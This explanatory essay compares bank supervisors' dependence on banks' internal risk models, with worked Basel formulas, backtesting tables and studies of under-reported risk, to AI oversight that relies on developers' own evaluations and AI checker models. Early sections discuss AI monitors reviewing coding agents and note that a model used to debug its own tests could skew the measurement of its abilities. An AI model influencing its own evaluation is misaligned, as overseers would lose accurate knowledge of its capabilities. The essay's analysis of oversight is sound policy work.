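# Oversight that relies on the overseen party's own tools and data

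## Why overseers use the instruments of those they oversee

Overseers have to judge whether a firm or an AI system is safe or follows a rule, and they need measurements to do so. In several fields, they get these measurements from the party they oversee, which owns the measuring instrument. That instrument may be a statistical risk model, a test suite, a log, or an AI model that grades other AI models. Bank supervisors have worked this way since the 1990s, and much of what outsiders know about the dangers of advanced AI models comes to them the same way.

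A bank has to fund part of its business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The minimum amount, called its capital requirement, rises with the risk of what the bank holds. Many large banks calculate that risk with an internal model, which the bank builds and its supervisor approves. The supervisor therefore starts from the bank's own figure, and the bank benefits from a low one because it then needs less capital and can lend or trade more with what it has.

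AI developers run dangerous-capability evaluations on their own models to test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as mounting a cyberattack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a typical case. The company ran most of the evaluations in-house. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It chose its safeguards based on that judgment. Outside testers, including the research organisation METR, contributed, but Anthropic set the thresholds and reached the verdict itself.

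In the newest arrangement, the overseen party is an AI model, and the people responsible for it use an AI checker model to grade, monitor or analyse its output. Both often come from the same company, and sometimes they are the same model. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for testing that same model and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a model with bad aims could influence the measurement of its own abilities this way. It thought the risk insignificant in this instance, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. This reasoning is a little circular, since the search for such goals was part of the same testing effort.

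### From flat weights to safety frameworks

Bank regulators used to set the measure of risk themselves. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a body of central banks and supervisors that writes international standards for banks, released the accord now known as Basel I. It asked banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A risk weight is the percentage at which a loan counts towards that total. An ordinary company loan counted at 100% and a home mortgage at 50%, so a bank needed $8 million of capital behind $100 million of company loans and $4 million behind the same sum in mortgages. The bank still supplied the balance sheet, but the Committee estimated the risk, and anyone could check the calculation. Critics found the fixed weights too blunt, according to a case study by the Yale Program on Financial Stability.

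The Basel Committee's 1988 accord dealt with credit risk, the chance that borrowers fail to repay. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula for market risk, the chance of loss when prices move. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the Committee agreed. *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets out the resulting rules. Each day the bank computes its value-at-risk (VaR), the trading loss, estimated by its model, that should be exceeded only a set share of the time, here 1 in 100. The model must assume a price shock equal to ten trading days' movement and use at least a year of price history. The capital charge is the previous day's VaR or three times the average over the last sixty business days, whichever is higher. A bank with an average VaR of $10 million would normally hold $30 million.

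At a 1996 panel, Daniel Zuberbühler of the Swiss Federal Banking Commission put market risk at about a tenth of a big Swiss bank's capital requirement (Hellwig and Staub, 1996, *Panel Discussion*). He could accept banks' own models for market risk because trading was not usually a bank's core business, but he said supervisors would be sceptical if they had to accept such models for credit risk. Robert Gumerlock of Swiss Bank Corporation looked forward to that extension. Basel II, in June 2004, let banks use their own models for credit risk too, so supervisors came to depend on those models for banks' core business. After the crisis of 2007–09, many people stopped believing the resulting capital ratios, and in 2017 the Basel Committee limited how far models could lower capital requirements.

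AI developers began to publish safety frameworks in 2023, Anthropic in September and OpenAI in December. In these frameworks, developers name the abilities that would make a model dangerous and promise tests and safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's version, in which the company defines the critical capability levels, designs the "early warning evaluations" and sets the threshold at which they raise an alert. Unlike banks' models, which replaced a standard that supervisors had written and could return to, the first AI frameworks were introduced where no such standard existed.

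### What overseers gain from the dependence

The most obvious reason is that the overseen party has the data and most of the people who understand it. Martin Hellwig, the economist who chaired the 1996 panel, could not imagine the Swiss commission acquiring a staff to match a large bank's, or the New York Fed trying to match Morgan Guaranty. Zuberbühler, who had to do the hiring, agreed. An outside examiner is always at a disadvantage against people who designed a model and work with it every day, and a supervisor who learned to do that work would soon get a job offer from a bank. Werner Hermann of the Swiss National Bank thought the worry was overdone, because nobody minds that a football referee plays worse than the players. He had a point, since checking a model takes less skill than making money with it. But unlike a referee, who can see the whole pitch, a supervisor sees only what the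 bank presents.

Duplication is also expensive. Samuel Theodore of the rating agency Moody's told the panel that even some very large European banks were staying with the standard method because they found an internal model too expensive to build. A supervisor who wanted a rival model for every bank would have to pay for many such models. With AI, the obstacle is volume. OpenAI uses AI models to review the work of its internal coding agents, and IT Brief UK reported that in five months the system covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. People can read a thousand transcripts but not tens of millions, so the checker model's alerts in effect determine which ones they see.

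Overseers also rely on the overseen party's tools and data because some of the information involved is secret. A bank's open positions would be worth money to its rivals, and the details of a test for weapons knowledge might help someone who wants a weapon. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential. They add that interpreting these details takes expertise, so publishing more of them would not by itself enable the public to judge safety. These are stronger reasons to withhold the details from the public than to withhold them from inspectors. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. They concede that an evaluator inside an AI company will see more trade secrets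 than one who tests from outside, and propose vetting, supervision and limits on what the evaluator may take away.

Overseers may use the overseen party's measure because it can be better than any rule they could write. Banks can also game fixed risk weights, without misreporting anything. Basel I gave mortgages half the weight of other loans, and Hellwig cited evidence that it had pushed banks out of those loans and into mortgages, which were more than half as risky. A model can also take account of positions that offset each other, where a cruder rule might require capital for each. Using models also keeps the rules shorter. Hermann recalled that the Swiss capital rules had grown from under two pages in the late 1970s to about fourteen. Despite his doubts, Hellwig thought that the risk measures of banks that want to survive were probably more useful than weights set from outside, and he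 saw no reasonable alternative to using models.

That last argument is weaker for AI, where there was hardly even a crude official rule to improve on. Access explains more, because developers decide who may examine their unreleased models. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

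### For and against self-assessment

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected comments on the question from companies and researchers. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) gives mostly practical reasons for self-assessment: companies have access to the relevant material, their internal methods were more mature at the time than those of outside evaluators, and assessing themselves tends to improve how they manage risk. Some commenters added that companies would search less thoroughly for problems if they had to publish the results, because the results would count against them.

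But NTIA noted that people may be more forgiving when they evaluate themselves, and concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that when only the industry studies its products, outsiders don't learn the results, even if the companies are scrupulous. In 1996, Hellwig raised a related problem with the Basel rules, which asked each bank to have an independent risk-control unit reporting to senior management. He asked why supervisors would impose a capital requirement at all if they trusted senior management to deal honestly with that unit, and what the unit's independence was worth if they did not.

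Outside auditors can also have conflicts of interest. Swiss bank auditors worked for both the commission and the bank that hired and paid them, and Zuberbühler did not want them to be the only ones approving models that so much of the bank's money depended on. Still, there is some evidence that outsiders help. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in unreleased AI models, which the developers then fixed. The arguments for self-assessment are good reasons to let the company take part in the measuring, but much weaker reasons to let it choose what the test covers or what the public learns about the test.

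### Four things the overseen party may control

The overseen party may control the instrument that turns evidence into a result, the raw data that go in, the conditions and scope of the test, and the publication of the result. These powers are separate, and an arrangement can divide them in many ways.

| | Bank's internal model | Developer's own capability test | AI model checking another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
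| Instrument | Bank builds it, supervisor approves it | Developer writes or selects the tests | Developer supplies the checker, often a relative of the checked model |
| Raw data | Bank's records of positions, loans and losses | Model's answers and logs, on the developer's machines | Output and logs of the checked model |
| Conditions and scope | Supervisor sets limits, bank chooses within them | Developer chooses model version, tools, time and effort | Developer chooses what the checker sees |
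| Publication | Bank publishes summary figures, supervisor keeps most of the rest confidential | Developer decides, within any legal duties | Developer decides, within any legal duties |

A test from the 1990s shows how an overseer can be independent on one of these points and dependent on others. Charles Freeland of the Bank for International Settlements described it to the panel that Hellwig and Staub recorded. Supervisors made up a trading book of about 200 positions and had a handful of banks calculate its risk, each with its own model. They set only a ten-day holding period and a 99% confidence level. The banks chose the other conditions, so one might use six months of past prices and another five years. The results differed widely, partly because of these choices and partly because the banks treated options and interpreted some positions differently. In later rounds the Committee used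 a better portfolio and set the parameters itself, and the results were much closer.

The supervisors had made the banks' figures comparable by controlling more of the conditions, but they had not shown that the figures were right, since models can agree and all be wrong. They also could not learn anything about a bank's real portfolio from an invented one. Gumerlock, who knew the work from inside, said that risk controllers worry much more about whether every trade has gone into the system than about quirks in the model. The Basel Committee kept test portfolios anyway, and told every bank that wanted to use a model to be able to evaluate one.

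*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI, between authority over an evaluation's design and authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. In the twelve African evaluation projects it examined, design authority alone never brought more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the party in control was often a funder or cloud provider rather than the developer under test. Still, the finding fits the common case in which an outside evaluator writes good questions but the developer decides which model the evaluator can test and for how many days.

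### Error, bias and fraud

A measurement by the overseen party can be wrong even when nobody intends it to be. In 1996 the Basel Committee listed several such weaknesses in banks' models: extreme price moves are more common than the usual statistics assume, the past can be a poor guide, end-of-day figures miss what happens during the day, and complex positions force the modeller to simplify. It tripled the VaR figure partly to cover these faults. The equivalent in AI is weak elicitation, which means putting too little effort into the prompts, tools, attempts and extra training that get a model to show its full ability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that assessments may not bring out everything a system can do.

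Incentives can bias a measurement even when every step in producing it is defensible. Suppose three reasonable choices of price history give a bank a VaR of $10 million, $13 million and $17 million. A bank that finds capital expensive will be drawn to the first, which requires it to hold the least, and its staff may sincerely believe in that figure. Hellwig expected banks to build models partly to measure risk and partly to minimise capital, or even to keep two sets of models. Gumerlock replied that keeping two sets would be illegal, because the rules tied the capital model to the one that governed trading. That reply addresses the concern about two sets, but not the concern that a single model could slightly understate risk. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams in AI companies to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a release stays on schedule.

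Falsification is a separate problem, and the institution is not always the one lying. Hellwig's examples were Barings, Daiwa and Sumitomo, where traders had hidden losses from their own employers. A bank can pass on a false figure in good faith, or because its senior managers found it convenient not to ask questions.

An overseer who receives only a result often can't tell what produced it. Suppose a bank reports a VaR of $10 million when the true figure is $20 million. Perhaps the model was fitted to a calm year, the bank tried several methods and reported the lowest figure, or a trader left out half the positions. The supervisor sees $10 million in every case. Later losses may expose the error, but only slowly, because any one bad day could be bad luck. A low score on a cyberattack test is just as ambiguous. The model may lack the skill, the testers may have given it poor tools or stopped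 trying once the score was convenient, or someone may have dropped the runs in which the model did well.

The difference matters because a remedy for one problem does not necessarily fix another. Multiplying VaR by three leaves a cushion for honest error and a modest tilt, but it does not cover a position missing from the records, which adds nothing to the total being multiplied. To catch a tilt, the overseer has to see the choices that the bank or developer considered and rejected. To catch a fraud, it needs records that the suspect could not alter. Brundage and colleagues grade AI audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust, and only the top level rules out material deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice on the lowest level and judged the upper two not yet feasible.

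## How a bank's own credit model sets its capital

For most banks, the largest risk is credit risk, the risk that borrowers will not repay. It accounted for 83% of risk-weighted assets on average across the European banks in *The Informational Content of Bank Risk Weights and the Role of Internal Ratings* (2026), by Bruno, Corielli and colleagues. A bank can therefore save much more capital by lowering its measured credit risk than by lowering its VaR.

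Basel II let banks measure this risk themselves under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. The bank estimates a few properties of each loan using a method its supervisor has approved. A formula written by the Basel Committee then converts the estimates into a risk weight, which is used to calculate how much capital the bank needs. Most of the problems researchers have found are in the bank's estimates rather than the formula.

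### From loan records to an approved estimate

The Basel Committee explained its reasoning in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). The bank sorts its borrowers into grades and gives each grade a probability of default (PD), the average share of borrowers in that grade who default within a year. Loss given default (LGD) is the percentage of the debt the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted, after selling any collateral. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe at the time of default, including whatever it is likely to draw from an unused credit line.

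The expected loss is the product of the three estimates. If a bank lends €100 million to companies with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%, it should expect to lose an average of €450,000 a year. Banks have to cover this average loss from loan income and provisions, which are sums set aside for bad loans, and they hold capital for years when losses are far higher.

The approach comes in two versions. In the foundation version, the bank estimates only the PD, and the rules supply the other inputs. The Basel II text published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) set the LGD at 45% for an ordinary unsecured loan to a company. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates LGD and EAD. Its LGD estimate should reflect a recession, when collateral sells for less. The Committee considered writing its own formula to convert average LGDs into recession ones, but left the conversion to banks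 because their methods were still changing.

A bank must show its supervisor that it meets the requirements before it can use its own model, and it must keep meeting them afterwards. Basel II required at least five years of data for estimating probabilities of default (PDs), but national supervisors could accept two years at the start of the new regime and raise the minimum by a year at a time. A supervisor could therefore approve a model based on data that didn't include a recession.

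### The formula and its symbols

For a loan to a large company that is not in default, the capital requirement per euro of exposure is K:

K = [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

Two of the symbols have formulas of their own:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

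The loan's risk-weighted assets equal its EAD times the risk weight, which is 12.5 × K. Here e is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Symbol | Meaning | Who sets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PD | Probability that the borrower defaults within a year | Bank |
| LGD | Share of the exposure lost in a default | Bank in the advanced version, rules in the foundation version |
| EAD | Amount owed at default | Bank in the advanced version, rules in the foundation version |
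| M | Effective maturity of the loan in years | Loan's terms, or a standard 2.5 years in the foundation version |
| R | Correlation: how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy | Committee, by a formula that uses the PD |
| w | Weight that moves R between 24% for the safest borrowers and 12% for the riskiest | Committee, by a formula that uses the PD |
| b | Slope that makes longer loans need more capital | Committee, by a formula that uses the PD |
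| 0.999 | Confidence level: capital should suffice in 999 years out of 1,000 | Committee |
| 12.5 | One divided by the 8% minimum capital ratio | Committee |
| N and G | The normal distribution function and its inverse | Standard mathematics |

The formula is based on a model by the economist Robert Merton, in which a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. Oldrich Vasicek extended the model to a portfolio of loans. In his version, the value of each company's assets depends partly on a single factor common to all the companies, roughly the state of the economy, and partly on factors specific to that company.

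G(PD) converts the bank's PD into a threshold for the company's assets. At a PD of 1%, the company defaults if its assets end up more than 2.33 standard deviations below their average outcome. G(0.999) represents an economic shock so severe that only one year in a thousand would be worse, and R determines how much of that shock reaches the company. N converts the result into the probability of default in such a year. Multiplying by LGD gives the loss, and subtracting PD × LGD removes the average loss that the bank has already covered. The last factor adds capital for longer loans, since their borrowers have more time to deteriorate.

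The Committee wanted each loan's capital to depend only on that loan, because most banks and supervisors could not have handled anything more complex. As a result, the formula does not account for concentration. A bank that lends only to shipping companies gets the same risk weights as one that spreads its loans across the economy, so its supervisor has to correct for this separately.

The Basel Committee chose the 99.9% confidence level partly to protect against errors in banks' own estimates. Like the tripling of value-at-risk (VaR), this protects against honest mistakes better than it discourages banks from reporting a low probability of default (PD), since a bank with optimistic estimates still needs less capital than one with cautious estimates.

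### A €100 million loan book at two default probabilities

Suppose a bank has lent €100 million to large companies, with a loss given default of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. Its staff could defend a probability of default of either 1% or 0.5%.

| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the one-in-1,000 year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year | €6.31 million | €4.40 million |
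| Minus expected loss | €0.45 million | €0.23 million |
| Maturity factor | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital requirement at 8% | €7.4 million | €5.6 million |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

These results agree with the Committee's current *Application guidance*, which lists risk weights of 82.06% and 61.88% for the same two PDs at an LGD of 40%. Risk weights are proportional to LGD, so multiplying the listed weights by 45/40 gives the numbers in the table.

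If the bank halves its estimate of the probability of default (PD), its capital requirement on €100 million of loans falls from €7.4 million by about €1.8 million, or a quarter. It could instead keep the €7.4 million of capital and lend €133 million. In the advanced version, the bank could save nearly as much by leaving the PD unchanged and lowering its estimate of loss given default (LGD) from 45% to 34%. A supervisor who checks only one of the two estimates can miss a change in the other.

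The curve is also steeper for safe borrowers. In this example, raising the PD from 0.5% to 1% adds 23 percentage points to the risk weight, while raising it from 4% to 5% adds only 10. Small changes to the PD therefore change the risk weight most for borrowers who rarely default, about whom the bank has the least evidence.

The Committee has since narrowed the range a little. Its current rules on the inputs, *IRB approach*, set a minimum PD of 0.05% for companies and banks, up from 0.03%, and a minimum of 25% for a bank's own LGD estimate on an unsecured company loan. Neither minimum would affect the choice between a PD of 0.5% and one of 1%.

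### German loans before and after approval

Germany phased in Basel II from 2007, which let researchers compare risk estimates that affected capital requirements with estimates that did not yet affect them. Banks that chose the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach moved their loans over in stages. The supervisor certified the models one portfolio at a time and delayed each approval until it was satisfied that the model was reliable. For several years, these banks had some loans under their own models and others still under the standard rules. They reported probabilities of default (PDs) for both groups, but a lower PD reduced the capital requirement only in the approved portfolios.

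*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses loan-level data from this period and concludes that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more where they had more to gain.

In a brief for the Cato Institute summarising an earlier version of the study, the three economists reported that loans in approved portfolios had lower reported PDs and risk weights than loans in waiting portfolios, yet more of them defaulted and the banks lost more on them. In a 2016 working paper, Behn and colleagues estimated that actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. In the €100 million example, a bank that reported a PD of 1% when the true figure was 1.5% to 2% would hold €7.4 million of capital when it needed €8.4 million to €9.2 million.

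The researchers also compared loans to the same firm in the same year, because the approved portfolios may have contained different kinds of companies, which the 2008–09 recession hit harder. The reported PD was still lower for loans under a bank's own model. This is hard to justify, because PD describes the borrower, and a firm does not become less likely to fail when the rules for its loan change. The recession also cannot be the whole explanation, since the pattern appeared in every year up to 2012.

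Banks also charged higher interest rates on loans in approved portfolios, even among loans to the same firm. Behn and his colleagues took this as a sign that the banks knew the loans were risky. Interest rates also depend on collateral and loan length, which can differ between two loans to the same firm, so the higher rates do not prove what the banks believed. But a bank that thought these borrowers were safer would have had little reason to charge them more.

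The supervisor's caution at the approval stage did not prevent any of this. Large banks gained the most, because only they could easily afford to comply with the IRB approach. In the earlier version of the study, banks that adopted the approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not.

Rougher evidence from other countries shows a pattern similar to the German one. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010. After banks received approval to use the IRB approach, their risk-weighted assets fell by 2.9 percentage points of total assets, which raised the average bank's capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points. The fall was larger at weakly capitalised banks and in countries where one supervisor oversaw many IRB banks. Balance-sheet data cannot show whether a loan was misrated,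 and a better model might lower risk weights for good reasons. That explanation fits less well for banks that later failed. Reported risk rose before failure at those on the standard rules, but it did not rise at those using the IRB approach, and it fell at the weakly capitalised IRB banks.

### Different banks, the same borrowers

Supervisors can also check a bank's estimate by asking other banks about the same borrower. The Basel Committee did this in its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), which asked 32 large international banks from 13 jurisdictions for their PDs and LGDs on a hypothetical portfolio of loans to governments, banks and large companies. Inspectors then visited 12 of the banks to find out why the estimates differed.

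The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed about how risky they were, most of all for governments and least for companies. To measure the effect on capital, the Committee assumed every bank had a capital ratio of 10% and replaced each bank's risk weights with the group's median. The ratio moved by less than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks. It moved by as much as two points for others, so a bank reporting 10% might have had 8% or 12% with the median risk weights.

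This calculation is rough because it assumes that a bank's deviation on the test borrowers carries over to all its loans of the same types, which made up about 40% of the participants' credit risk-weighted assets. As with the trading book supervisors invented in the 1990s, closer agreement among the banks would not have shown that they were right.

The Committee measured how much banks' estimates differed but did not test whether the low ones came from banks that needed them. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, could test this on real loans because US banks often share large loans and federal regulators collect each bank's estimates for them. They had the probabilities of default (PDs) that 15 banks reported for 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013, and compared each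 bank's PD with the median for the same loan in the same quarter.

Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default (PDs). The difference between a low-capital and a high-capital bank could reach one percentage point, which could change risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by 33%. Similarly, under the Basel formula, a fall in PD from 1.5% to 0.5% cuts the risk weight by about a third. Reporting low PDs raises a bank's capital ratio, so if some banks were merely more optimistic than others, those reporting lower PDs should have looked better capitalised, not worse, other things being equal.

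The bias was stronger for loans that made up more of a bank's portfolio, where a lower PD saves more capital. It was also stronger for risky borrowers. The formula is flatter at high PDs, so a bank has to lower the PD further to get the same saving. The bias was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know little.

The comparison has weaknesses. On average, only 2.4 banks reported estimates for a loan, and when there are two, the median is the midpoint between their estimates. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, during which the old rules set their capital, so for them the incentive lay mostly in the future. The comparison also measures the banks' estimates against each other rather than against actual defaults, so it cannot reveal a bias that all the banks shared.

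### How much honest differences can explain

The Committee introduced the IRB approach to produce differences between banks' risk weights, so such differences are not bad in themselves. For €100 million of company loans with an LGD of 45%, the formula requires about €1.6 million of capital at a PD of 0.05% and €15.4 million at a PD of 10%. Basel I's flat weight required €8 million in both cases. A flat weight gives banks a reason to lend to weak companies, because those loans earn more interest but require the same capital.

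Most of the variation in risk weights seems to be intended. The Basel Committee attributed up to three quarters of the differences in average credit risk weights to differences in the assets the banks held. Some of the rest arose because national supervisors applied the rules differently.

Bruno and her colleagues make the best recent case for banks' internal models. They compared each bank's risk-weighted assets, as a share of total assets, with how risky investors considered the bank, as implied by its share price. They found no significant relationship across their whole sample of European banks, but they did find one among banks that used internal models. It was stronger the more a bank used the models, especially for company loans under the advanced version. It also held among weakly capitalised banks and during the financial crisis.

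This is good evidence that the models contain information that standard risk weights lack. It does not show that the risk weights are at the right level, which the capital requirement depends on. If every IRB bank cut its risk weights by a quarter, riskier banks would still have higher ones, and the relationship with market prices would remain. Bruno and her colleagues accept that internal models may both lower average risk weights and track risk better. In the Committee's exercise, too, the 32 banks ranked borrowers alike but disagreed about the level of risk.

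The same-borrower results are harder to reconcile with the defence, because different holdings cannot explain why two banks give the same company different PDs. The banks may instead have different data, because one knows the company better or has lent to similar firms through a worse recession. But differences in data should produce errors in both directions, and it is not clear why banks with more favourable data about their borrowers are so often short of capital.

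Lasting differences in banks' attitudes to risk don't fully explain why banks with less capital report lower probabilities of default (PDs). A relaxed bank might sincerely report low PDs and also choose to hold little capital, but the link remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in attitude. PDs from low-capital banks were also worse at explaining the interest rates on loans the banks had arranged than PDs from high-capital banks. A relaxed bank should still set its interest rates in line with its own estimates, so this looks more like reporting to suit the regulator. A bank could conceivably grow more relaxed just as its capital runs down, and the comparison over time would not rule that out. The interest-rate result also qualifies the optimistic reading of Bruno's study, because it suggests that pressure on capital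 can make estimates less informative as well as lower.

Regulators eventually reached a similar conclusion, that internal models tended to underestimate risk. A 2024 EU law, available on EUR-Lex, attributes this finding to analysis done after the financial crisis and gives it as the reason for the output floor.

Regulators could routinely check banks by comparing their estimates for the same borrowers, and US regulators expanded their data collection partly for this purpose. Plosser and Santos warn that a bank that expects the comparison may report what it thinks other banks will report, instead of what it believes about the loan. Estimates would then converge without becoming more accurate.

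### Why defaults take years to expose a wrong estimate

A supervisor could check a bank's estimates of the probability of default (PD) by waiting and counting the defaults. One loan's outcome is almost no evidence about its PD, since the borrower either defaults or does not, so the supervisor has to look at a group of loans, and even a group has few defaults.

Suppose a bank with 200 similar borrowers reports a probability of default (PD) of 0.5% when the true figure is 1%. Its model predicts one default a year, but the bank will see two on average. There is still a 40% chance of one default or none in any given year, which would seem to confirm the model. Suppose also that the supervisor objects only when the number of defaults is so high that it would occur less than 5% of the time if the model were correct. The table shows how often this supervisor would catch the error, assuming the bank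 keeps 200 borrowers and their defaults are independent.

| Years of data | Average defaults at a PD of 0.5% | Average defaults at a PD of 1% | Defaults needed before the supervisor objects | Chance of catching the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 54% |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 84% |

After five years, the supervisor has only slightly more than a 50% chance of noticing that the PD is half what it should be. Throughout that time, the bank in the €100 million example holds a quarter less capital than it needs.

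Real defaults cluster in recessions rather than occurring independently, which makes the task harder. The Basel formula takes this into account. If its assumptions hold, a large group of borrowers with a true PD of 0.5% will have a default rate of 2% or more about one year in twenty. A bank whose borrowers default at four times the predicted rate can therefore plausibly blame a bad year rather than its model.

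Adding borrowers does not solve this. Even if a loan book were so large that the luck of individual companies averaged out completely, with a true PD of 1% its default rate would pass that 2% mark in only about 13% of years. The supervisor needs more years of data, ideally including a recession, and by the time it has them the bank may have changed both its model and its customers.

The same scarcity affects the bank when it builds the model. An honest bank with 200 borrowers, a true probability of default of 1% and the two years of data that Basel II initially allowed has about a 24% chance of observing a default rate of 0.5% or less. The supervisor could not distinguish that bank's estimate from the estimate of a bank that chose the short record because it looked better.

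A bank may have no defaults to count among its safest borrowers. At the current minimum PD of 0.05%, a group of 200 companies should produce one default every ten years. Governments also default very rarely, so it is unsurprising that the banks in the Committee's exercise disagreed most about them.

Even when evidence eventually shows that a credit model performed badly, the bank may face little consequence. Plosser and Santos pointed out that the rules specified no penalty for this. Trading produces a new profit or loss every day, so the Committee could build a much faster test for trading models and penalize banks that failed it.

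## How trading losses test a bank's own risk figure

The Basel Committee published its test of trading models in January 1996, alongside the rules that let banks use those models to set capital. Under its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a supervisor compares a bank's value-at-risk (VaR) with about 250 daily trading results a year and raises the bank's capital requirement if it does badly on the test.

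### Counting exceptions

An exception is a day on which the bank loses more than its VaR, which should happen once in 100 trading days. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the past twelve months. A high count raises the multiplier on its average VaR from 3 to as much as 4.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Probability if the model is accurate | Probability if losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should |
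| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound if it wants to avoid the increase. It documents and explains each exception. If the bank left out an overseas office's positions or modelled some instruments too crudely, the increase should apply. If markets suddenly became so volatile that nearly every model failed, the supervisor may waive the increase. In the red zone, the increase to 4 is almost automatic, and for the most serious faults the supervisor can forbid the bank to use the model.

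The capital requirement depends on losses over ten days, but the test uses a one-day VaR because a large bank's positions change too much in ten days for a fair comparison. Many banks calculate their ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which is right only if price moves on successive days are unrelated. The backtest does not check this step, so a bank can pass even if its ten-day figure is poor.

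The bank supplies both the value-at-risk (VaR) figure and the profit or loss it is compared with. The profit or loss is harder to adjust because it depends mostly on market prices, so the supervisor can use it to check the bank's model without building a rival one.

### How much a year of results reveals

An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average in 250 days, but it has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more by chance. If losses exceed VaR on two days in 100 instead of one, the bank should expect five exceptions, but it still has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone, with four or fewer exceptions.

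Moving the boundary would reduce one error but increase the other. If the yellow zone began at seven exceptions, 1.4% of accurate models would fall in the yellow or red zone, but 76.4% of the models that fail twice as often as they should would stay in the green zone. The Committee used three zones because no single boundary kept both errors low.

When losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should, the VaR figure may be only slightly wrong in dollars. If trading results follow a normal distribution, it is about 12% too low, so the bank reports $8.8 million when the true figure is $10 million. If losses exceed VaR three times as often as they should, the figure is 19% too low, and the chance of staying in the green zone drops to 12.8%. The test therefore usually catches a VaR that is about a fifth too low, as long as the error lasts all year. The chance of catching a halved probability of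 default among 200 borrowers in one year is far lower, at 14%.

A bank that understates its VaR for a shorter time is much harder to catch. Suppose a bank reports a VaR that is 20% too low for one quarter and an accurate one for the other three. It should expect just under four exceptions over the year, and it has about a two-thirds chance of staying in the green zone.

These probabilities also assume that exceptions on different days are independent, but real exceptions cluster. A model based on the past year's prices reacts late when markets turn volatile, so it can produce several exceptions in a few weeks. A poor model may produce none in a calm year.

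### Capital saved now, a possible penalty later

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) explain in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* that a bank can immediately reduce the capital it needs by reporting a low VaR, and is penalized later only if losses happen to expose the understatement. A bank that is short of capital may value this delay most, because raising money from shareholders is expensive while the bank is weak and may be cheaper by the time the exceptions have accumulated.

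The Committee chose the multiplier increases in the yellow zone to bring a faulty model roughly back to the 99% standard, so the penalties are not high enough to remove this temptation. A bank that reports $8.8 million instead of $10 million holds $26.5 million of capital at a multiplier of 3. After five exceptions, its multiplier rises to 3.4 and its requirement to $30 million, the amount it would have held if it had reported honestly.

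The next table extends this calculation to larger understatements. It uses the Committee's probabilities, a true VaR of $10 million and normally distributed results.

| Days in 100 when losses exceed the reported VaR | Reported VaR | Chance of staying green | Capital while green | Average capital, including penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (accurate) | $10.0 million | 89% | $30.0 million | $30.5 million |
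| 2 | $8.8 million | 44% | $26.5 million | $29.3 million |
| 3 | $8.1 million | 13% | $24.3 million | $29.4 million |
| 5 | $7.1 million | 0.5% | $21.2 million | $27.9 million |

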